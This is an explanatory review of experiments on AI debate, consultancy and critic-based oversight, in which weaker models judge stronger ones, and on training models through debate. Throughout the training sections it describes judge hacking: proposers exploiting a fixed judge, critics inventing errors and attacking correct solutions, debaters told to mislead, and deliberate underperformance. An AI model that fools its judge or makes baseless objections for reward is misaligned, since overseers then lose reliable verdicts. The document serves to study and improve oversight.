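In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced by the consultant whether the answer it chose was right or wrong. In open debate, they accepted right choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. The made-up figures below show why this pattern could help training even where it lowers the judge's accuracy.

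| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the model's choice when it is right | 90% | 85% |
| Judge accepts the model's choice when it is wrong | 90% | 55% |
| Judge's accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 74% | 77% |
| Judge's accuracy if the model is right 95% of the time | 86% | 83% |

With the more accurate model, open debate does worse, because there are few wrong answers to catch and the opponent raises doubts about many right ones. Always accepting the model's answer would beat both protocols in either case. But the consultancy judge rewards wrong answers as often as right ones, which gives the model no incentive to be right. The debate judge rewards right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

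A reader commenting on the forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggested even tougher baselines. One was to generate eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever the judge found most convincing. The reader thought this test somewhat unrealistic, because the consultant would know exactly what the judge will believe. Another was to train a consultant to be convincing while giving it a slight preference for bad answers. If it still argued for the truth, that would suggest that the protocol itself pushes models towards honesty and that the researchers had not just been lucky.

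### A critic that may agree

The most detailed test against open consultancy is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal published in May 2026. Nobody in their debates has to defend an assigned side:

1. A model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
2. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons.
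3. Both make further speeches, writing at the same time in each round.
4. A weaker model reads the problem and the whole transcript, then decides whether the solution is correct.

In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The researchers also tried showing the judge only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

The programming problems were a sample of 976 from CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with hidden tests. The logic problems were the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

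The researchers measured verdicts by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For verdicts of "correct", precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the correct solutions that receive them. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 61% accurate. Its F1 is about 76% for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 38%.

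The table also includes mathematics results from a June update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The figures are macro-F1 in per cent, and the numbers in the models' names are parameter counts in billions.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
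| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
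| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In three of the original five pairings, debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points. The difference was not significant in the other two, though the data are consistent with a benefit from debate of up to about three to five points.

The 14-point gain on code depended partly on the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before reaching a verdict. In some transcripts, the Qwen3.5-35B judge invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and overruled two debaters who were both right. With simpler instructions, its score rose to 77.4% in consultancy and 84.7% in debate, so debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points. The researchers treat this as the more reliable estimate for that pairing. They did not try the simpler instructions on the logic puzzles.

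In mathematics, debate's advantage is larger when measured against consultancy than against showing the judge the solution alone. Consultancy, a one-sided defence of the solution, lowered all three judges' scores by persuading them to accept wrong solutions. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher in debate than in consultancy, but no higher than with the solution alone, so debate only avoided the harm from consultancy. For the larger Qwen pair, debate's benefit over the solution alone was five to seven points, less than half of its benefit over consultancy.

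### Fewer wrong solutions approved

In the three original pairings where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. This improvement is useful for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat its mistake, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

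The critic helped by giving the judge something specific to test. On code, it might supply an input for which the program gives the wrong output. On a grid puzzle, it might show that the proposed rule does not fit one of the grids. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception to the general pattern. When it saw only the solution, it rejected too many correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve. Reading the critic's opening statement raised its approval rate for these correct solutions by 33 percentage points.

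On code, the researchers gave the judges solutions from two consultants, without a critic. The consultants worked independently, and each defended their own solution. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one did worse.

The later speeches added no measurable benefit. Where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict on 94 to 99% of problems whether they read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that AI judges needed only one or two rounds. It also weakens the case that debate offers more than a critique, because in the 2018 proposal, replies are supposed to expose bad criticisms. The researchers point out that replies could still be useful while models are learning to debate, but they did not test this.

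### When the judge can use the critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The critic's skill relative to the judge predicted the gains from debate better than its skill relative to the proposer. In every original pairing, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, solving 60 to 74% of problems but classifying solutions with a macro-F1 of 76 to 91%. But in the two pairings where debate failed, the judge already classified solutions about as well as the critic, so the critic could add little.

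To see how the judges used the criticism, the researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The ranges cover the versions with and without later speeches.

| Judge | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges that debate helped | 78–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

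The two weaker judges stopped checking when a critic was present. In their transcripts, they noted that the critic disagreed but didn't test whether the objection was sound. When they did try to check, they often made basic arithmetic mistakes.

On code, the researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the model that played the debaters. The judge's score in consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5%, while its score in debate stayed at about 84%, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3.3. Using a more capable judge and adding a critic largely fixed the same errors.

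The researchers call the condition a hypothesis because it rests on only five original pairings. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either would matter alone. The condition could also be hard to check where it is most needed, because measuring how well a critic classifies solutions requires an answer key.

### How much the judge contributes

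Where debate helped in the original experiments, the judge scored within three points of the critic. A developer who used the critic's verdict alone would have done about as well. That would be acceptable if the critic were reliable, but oversight is meant to catch unreliable models.

In the June update, Elasky and colleagues looked at how the judges did on code when the critic was wrong. Debate had helped the Qwen3.5-35B judge, but its recall fell from 88% when the critic was right to 47% when the critic was wrong. The other two judges also did much worse. Some of the drop is because critics tend to fail on harder problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to check for itself. The high rates of checking in the table above seem to conflict with this, but they came only from transcripts where the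 verdict was right, and a judge can work through an example and still adopt the critic's mistake.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two further objections in the comments. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate automatically. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random scores 50% by approving half of them but only about 40% by approving nine in ten, and consultancy makes judges approve more. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect added only about one point on code, where the measured gain was 14 points. They also reported ordinary accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original pairings and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two mathematics pairings that gained. These gains are smaller than those in macro-F1 but still significant, so the choice of measure does not explain the result.

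The commenter also objected that a critic free to agree makes the format an elaborate grading procedure rather than an adversarial debate, and that scalable oversight needs tests in the adversarial setting. This objection is harder to answer. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial and plan to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial games. Their results support using a capable, cooperative critic to mark checkable work, but their experiments do not test whether an honest debater can beat one trying to deceive the judge.

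### Models that settle their own disagreement

If a weak judge struggles to decide between two experts, the experts can try to settle the question themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow this idea from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that have given different answers state their reasons. In each later turn, both identify the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and then keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

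The researchers compared this with a debate in which neither model could change its answer, and with double consultancy, in which each model made its case without seeing the other's. They used 620 multiple-choice questions from three very difficult collections and kept only questions that exactly one of the two models initially got right. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered 20% correctly without help. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three collections.

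| Models advising the judge | Judge | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Always believing the better adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o mini | 61.9% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 56.8% | 48.8% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o mini | 56.9% | 47.8% | 67.4% | 64.9% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma 3 4B | 52.4% | 44.8% | 67.8% | 64.9% |

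Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. One of the two advisers was always right at the start, so a coin toss between them would have scored 50%. The debates therefore did not help these judges decide which adviser to believe, and two separate explanations worked better. Disagreement resolution beat both, but only with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. With GPT-4o and Claude, it scored about eight points less than always believing Claude.

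Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges on each collection by their unaided scores. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. The stronger judges could apparently get useful information from the opposing arguments.

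A simplified version of the researchers' formula explains the pattern. Let *A* be the chance that the models end up agreeing on the right answer, *D* the chance that they still disagree at the end, and *q* the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is about

*A* + *D* × *q*.

In debate, the models never agree, so *A* is 0, *D* is 1 and the accuracy is *q*. For a very weak judge, *q* is close to one half. Disagreement resolution is then better whenever the models' agreed answers are right more often than the judge would be.

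The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore provided almost no oversight, and its accuracy depended on whether the model that started out right persuaded the other or gave in. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on AI. They also assume in their experiments that both models are trying to find the truth. They say that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate, but in a debate the judge still sees the opposing case, whereas in disagreement resolution a dishonest model can remove that case by persuading the other model.

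### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to predict how these methods will fare as the overseen models become more capable. Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They use Elo ratings, as Khan and colleagues did for persuasiveness. Each model has one rating for general ability and another for each role, and the difference between the two players' role ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning. A role rating can stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game.

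In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the two debaters are Houdinis. The judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed constant. The researchers expected the debaters' result because the debaters oppose each other, so any gain in persuasiveness helps both sides.

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. A summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, gives success rates for nested oversight of 51.7% with debate and 10% with a game in which the Guard inspects code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that debate had the highest rate of the four games at the same gap in ratings, and that all four rates fell as the overseen system became stronger. Errors add up along the chain, so if three steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only about half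 the time.

A wide capability gap thus makes oversight less likely to succeed, although debate's advantage over consultancy on code was larger with the Qwen3.5-35B judge than with the stronger model that replaced it. Both can be true because a weaker judge has more to gain from a good critic but may be too weak to use one, as Qwen3-4B was. The success rates also assume that the debaters really argue against each other. If two capable models cooperated to mislead the judge, their skill would no longer cancel out.

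## Training models by debate

Most of the debaters described so far were finished models following instructions, but the 2018 proposal uses debate to train models. If a finished model happens to mislead the judge, the result is one wrong verdict. During training, misleading the judge also earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to do it again. After thousands of debates, a trick that first worked by accident may appear in almost every answer. Researchers call this judge hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model exploits the judge's errors.

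Training also changes the measure of success. After training, developers can use the model's first answer alone, so they care more about whether that answer is right than about how often the judge was right. The first training experiments still measured the judge's accuracy, but those from 2026 measured the accuracy of the answers.

### Early trials with hidden stories

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained models at Anthropic to debate two-option QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. A model based on Claude 2 wrote an argument for each answer without seeing the opposing one, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents' arguments. The winning argument earned a reward equal to the margin by which the judge preferred it, and the losing argument received an equal penalty. He trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers.

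After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that trained on the same questions but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but more persuasive debaters did not clearly make judges more accurate. The improvement therefore seems to have come from training the judge, which requires an answer key.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments, and the debaters were copies of the much smaller Llama 3 8B. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech and continued the debate from both. It then learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

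Training raised the model's win rate against its other versions from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The researchers also trained consultants to persuade the same judge. The consultants became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while trained consultants seemed to quote less. The debaters that did well with this judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. This correlation was much weaker for consultants, which suggests they learned what worked on the judge they were trained to persuade.

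The opponent's replies added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% with two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% with debate. Seven of debate's nine percentage points over a single consultant therefore came from letting the judge read both sides together.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

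Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to predict where training would lead without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was right. Each question therefore took more than 52,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost about $500.

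The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, which Khan and colleagues had used to make debaters more persuasive. The proposer draws *n* solutions at random and submits the one the judge likes best. If there are *N* solutions and *r* is a solution's rank, counting from the worst, the chance of submitting it is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

If a proposer draws from 50 equally likely solutions, its chance of drawing the judge's favourite is 2% with one draw and 18% with ten. Training also makes highly rewarded outputs more common.

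A critic can change which solution this process favours. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution a score of 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so selection favours the wrong one. If critiques lower the wrong solution's score to 0.3 and the right one's to 0.7, selection favours the right one.

The main test covered 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong or only sometimes got right. They came from three collections of programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points, but on the programming problems it made the judge more approving and the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy and countered this judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

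However, having the critic submit the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than an ordinary one, made no measurable difference. According to a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's reactions to them, and little came from choosing the harshest. Self-play, in which the proposer and critic improve together, is central to the case for training by debate. But if an ordinary critic is enough, developers could train only the proposer.

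A stronger critic can help the judge reject a wrong answer. In one example, a wrong program used a formula for the average length of a random walk. In a simple case, a counter starts in the middle of three squares in a row and moves to a random neighbouring square until it has visited both ends. The formula gives an average of 6 moves. A weak critique also calculated 6, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

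The correct average is 5, because the first move reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong number, and it still convinced the judge completely. On another problem, even the best critic could not find a failing example, and selecting the critiques that most influenced the judge made the chosen solutions less accurate.

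Selection is weaker than training in two ways. It can only choose among what the model already writes, whereas training can gradually produce behaviour the original model would almost never show. It also treats each question separately, so it cannot show a trick learned on one question being used on others. Arcadia Alignment therefore leaves open whether a trained critic would become useful under stronger pressure or on harder questions.

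### Better answers from a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained their debaters on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless criticisms. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. As training went on, the judge rejected more correct solutions.

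These made-up figures show how answers can improve while verdicts get worse.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions the judge approves | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions the judge approves | 60% | 10% |
| Judge's accuracy if 80% of solutions are right | 80% | 42% |
| Advantage of being right | 30 points | 20 points |

The later judge is wrong more than half the time, but it is still more likely to approve a right solution than a wrong one, so the proposer has an incentive to solve the problem. That advantage is smaller, and it could disappear if the critic became persuasive enough to get every solution rejected. Wells and colleagues showed one training run for each protocol, too few to tell how large or reliable the improvement is.

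### Google DeepMind's training experiment

The largest test so far with capable models is Google DeepMind's, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported in August 2026. It also uses mathematics, where an answer key can show exactly when the judge goes wrong. Each debate has four steps:

1. The proposer, which the paper calls the generator, reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution with a final answer.
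2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique, but not the private reasoning. It decides eight separate times whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Both lose reward for formatting errors, and the critic also loses reward for exceeding its word limit.

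One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both the solutions and the critiques. To improve its critiques, the researchers had it write several for the same solution and compared their rewards. They improved its solutions in the same way, by comparing several for the same problem. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

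The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half were for training and half for testing. The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only the solution. They also trained a model directly on the answer key to estimate the best result they could expect. In the debate and RLAIF conditions, they used the answer key only to measure progress.

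| Training method | What determines the reward | Best accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | The judge, after reading the solution | 72.63% |
| Debate | The judge, after reading the solution and critique | 74.74% |
| Answer key | Whether the final answer is correct | 77.30% |

The researchers describe debate as recovering about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

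This percentage makes the gain sound larger than it is, since debate added only about two percentage points. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together. The comparison pools three RLAIF runs and four debate runs, while the answer-key figure comes from one run.

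### Measuring how far the judge was misled

The more important result is what happened after the peak. To track it, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the answer key. A score of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. The formula is

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

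where *TP* is the number of right answers the judge approves, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it approves and *FN* the right answers it rejects.

Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves them all, but it also approves 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Then *TP* is 75, *TN* is 10, *FP* is 15 and *FN* is 0, so

MCC = (75 × 10 − 15 × 0) / √(90 × 75 × 25 × 10) = 750 / 1,299 ≈ 0.58.

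If the proposer then learns to get 20 of the 25 wrong answers approved, the judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 80%, but the MCC falls to about 0.40. The MCC is more sensitive here because it reflects how few wrong answers the judge still catches. It would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject right answers.

Under RLAIF, the proposer's reward kept rising while the MCC and then the accuracy of its answers declined. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer's most common trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. With debate, the MCC took much longer to decline and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but did not develop the other tricks.

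A developer with an answer key could stop an RLAIF run when accuracy peaks. Without one, the developer would see only the rising reward and would probably train past that point. So the practical advantage of a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is larger than two points of accuracy.

Judge hacking also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Training on the answer key produced a large gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones, but the gap was much smaller with training on the judge's verdicts. The researchers suggest that a trick which fools the judge on one problem often works on others, while different problems need different mathematics. They warn that even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour widely.

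The comparison between debate and RLAIF is imperfect because debate training was slower. To keep it stable, the researchers made each model update about a quarter of the size used for RLAIF, and they used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. The slower training may explain part of the delay in judge hacking. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because other changes to the debate, such as adding a rebuttal, also affected how reliable the judge remained.

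To test whether the two sides were really improving, the researchers also had each play slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for about the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies and start lying again.

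Simpler changes to RLAIF did not help. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell more steeply.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem alone and had to rely more on the debaters. The researchers compared RLAIF, debate and a longer debate in which the proposer answered the critique.

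With this weaker judge, the longer debate worked best and RLAIF worst, measured by how robust the judge was and how accurate the answers were. The rebuttal brought accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. A rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary tests with the standard judge.

Tests of finished models could not have shown this. Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches made no measurable difference, but they had not trained their debaters. An untrained critic may not have learned to make the false objections that a rebuttal is supposed to expose. In DeepMind's shorter debates, the critic often invented errors, and the weaker judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, the judge's assessments became more mathematical, although the reply often relied on forceful language instead of better arguments.

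### Debaters told to mislead

The researchers also tested whether training would correct models instructed to mislead, by telling the proposer to give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, and sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. As training continued, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model without the instruction. With the standard judge, debate again kept the verdicts reliable for longer than RLAIF did.

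With the weaker judge, they also told the critic to make the judge reach the wrong verdict in every case. The proposer's peak accuracy was again about the same as in ordinary debate, but the judge did worse. Training did not stop this critic from inventing errors, because the invented errors misled the judge.

The proposer probably recovered because solving a problem was the easiest way to win. This is encouraging, but an instruction is much easier to override than a goal the model acquired in earlier training. The test also depends on the model trying answers that earn more reward. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that deliberately underperformed on some topics, and found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the debaters' improvement.

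### Why the critic needed a word limit

DeepMind's positive results depend on a limit on critique length, which was not part of the original proposal. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote more and more, soon won almost every debate and caused the proposer's accuracy to collapse. The judge tended to favour longer critiques. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward when a critique exceeded them.

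The critic already has an advantage because it can choose its attack after reading the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers say they want the critic to argue as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, like a highly motivated defence lawyer. They accept that it may lie, because they will keep only the proposer's first answer. Such a critic could be useful if it forces the proposer to write solutions that survive any attack.

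However, a critic that nearly always wins gives the proposer little to learn from. Suppose the critic becomes so persuasive that, on each vote, the judge has only a 2% chance of approving a right answer and a 1% chance of approving a wrong one. The judge would then reject a right answer on all eight votes about 85% of the time, and a wrong one about 92% of the time. Almost every solution would earn nothing, so the rewards would barely distinguish better solutions from worse ones.

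The limit kept the game balanced, and training gave similar results at all three lengths. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Even with shorter limits, the critic often objected to minor ambiguities in a problem's wording. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic also found real gaps in the proposer's reasoning.

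Telling the critic to be honest did not stop it from arguing against correct solutions. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but both came to behave the same way because both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Early in training the critics often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did.

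A word limit could also stop the critic from explaining subtle errors, which may take more than 150 words to explain and are where the critic would be most useful. The researchers think that debate training with current models and protocols will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly calls debate a promising training method but describes preventing models from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

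### Recognising errors and convincing the judge

The critic stopped improving early, possibly because it could not recognise more errors. To check, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. They rewarded one critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and another for getting the judge to the correct verdict, whether by supporting the solution or attacking it.

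The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly. The model could therefore recognise many errors but had trouble making arguments that changed the judge's mind. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap on some tasks between detecting a flaw and explaining it. Here, part of the cause may be the judge, whose votes may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

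The judge's task was also harder than it needed to be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Even when the critic correctly identified a bad step, the judge might have had to solve the problem before reaching a verdict. In theory, debate should spare the judge this work by reducing the dispute to one step. The researchers have not tested whether having the judge assess the reasoning instead of the final answer would make truthful criticism easier to learn.

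Debate training also takes more compute and engineering work than RLAIF. It took more training steps to reach peak performance, partly because half of each batch went to the critic. If one model plays both roles, learning one may interfere with learning the other, but using two models would double the memory required. The software is more complicated too, and developers have to adjust the game until neither side dominates.

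### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

In both experiments, debate could improve the proposer's answers, but Wells and colleagues saw judge hacking get worse, while DeepMind found that debate reduced it. The DeepMind researchers suggest that differences in the task and the models may explain this. The Qwen3 model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left more room for training to improve it. DeepMind used harder problems and a more capable model, and did not need to weaken it.

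An easy task could encourage false criticism. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, a critic can win at most five debates by exposing real errors, so it has a lot to gain from attacking correct work. If 70 are right, it can win up to 30 honestly. The harder task weakens the incentive to mislead the judge but doesn't remove it, because most solutions are still correct.

The limit on critiques probably matters more. When DeepMind's critic could write freely, it also came to dominate the game, so a harder task and a more capable model were not enough to prevent judge hacking. But the limit may not explain everything, because accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs while it kept rising in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. Differences in the judges or training methods may account for that.

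The evidence also conflicts on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising it, while DeepMind reports that preliminary runs with an unchanging critic did no better than RLAIF. One possible reason is that a proposer can learn to defeat a fixed critic over a long training run, just as it learns to fool a fixed judge, whereas selection among 50 solutions may stop before this happens. Training both sides can also fail, as in Guan and Hou's prover-estimator experiments, where the debaters settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. Researchers could test these explanations by training against fixed and learning critics on the same problems, with and without the word limit.

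## How judges' beliefs and biases affect debate

Debate training rewards models for persuading the judge. If judges respond to something other than correctness, such as how well a conclusion fits what they already believe, a model can win by supplying that instead. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in a 2019 essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that whether people judge debates well is an empirical question that social scientists should help answer.

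### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of judges' prior beliefs by using factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have firm opinions. Debates about hidden short stories could not test this, because judges have no firm opinions about the plot of a story they haven't read. The researchers recruited some judges with mainstream beliefs and others with sceptical ones, and had them evaluate the claims through debate or consultancy. They also tested AI judges, some of them instructed to answer as a person with a particular background.

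*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate worked better than consultancy. AI judges playing a person were more accurate than human judges and AI judges without such a role. However, participants judged more than one debate, so one debate may have influenced their verdict on the next. Most participants had also heard a great deal about both subjects beforehand.

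For the newer paper, published in October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues looked for subjects that people might have a hunch about but know little about. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and planets outside the solar system, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, holding back an existing market, or that it only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In the consultancy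 experiment, participants questioned a single copy instead.

| Protocol and general belief | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 → 66 |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 → 70 |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 → 73 |
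| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 → 74 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points. Consultancy left accuracy about the same but raised people's confidence by 16 points. People who began with the wrong general belief improved most after a debate, but their accuracy was still worse than chance.

### How much of the gain is real

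Although the debate group clearly improved, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Random guessing between two options would average 50%, and it would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time.

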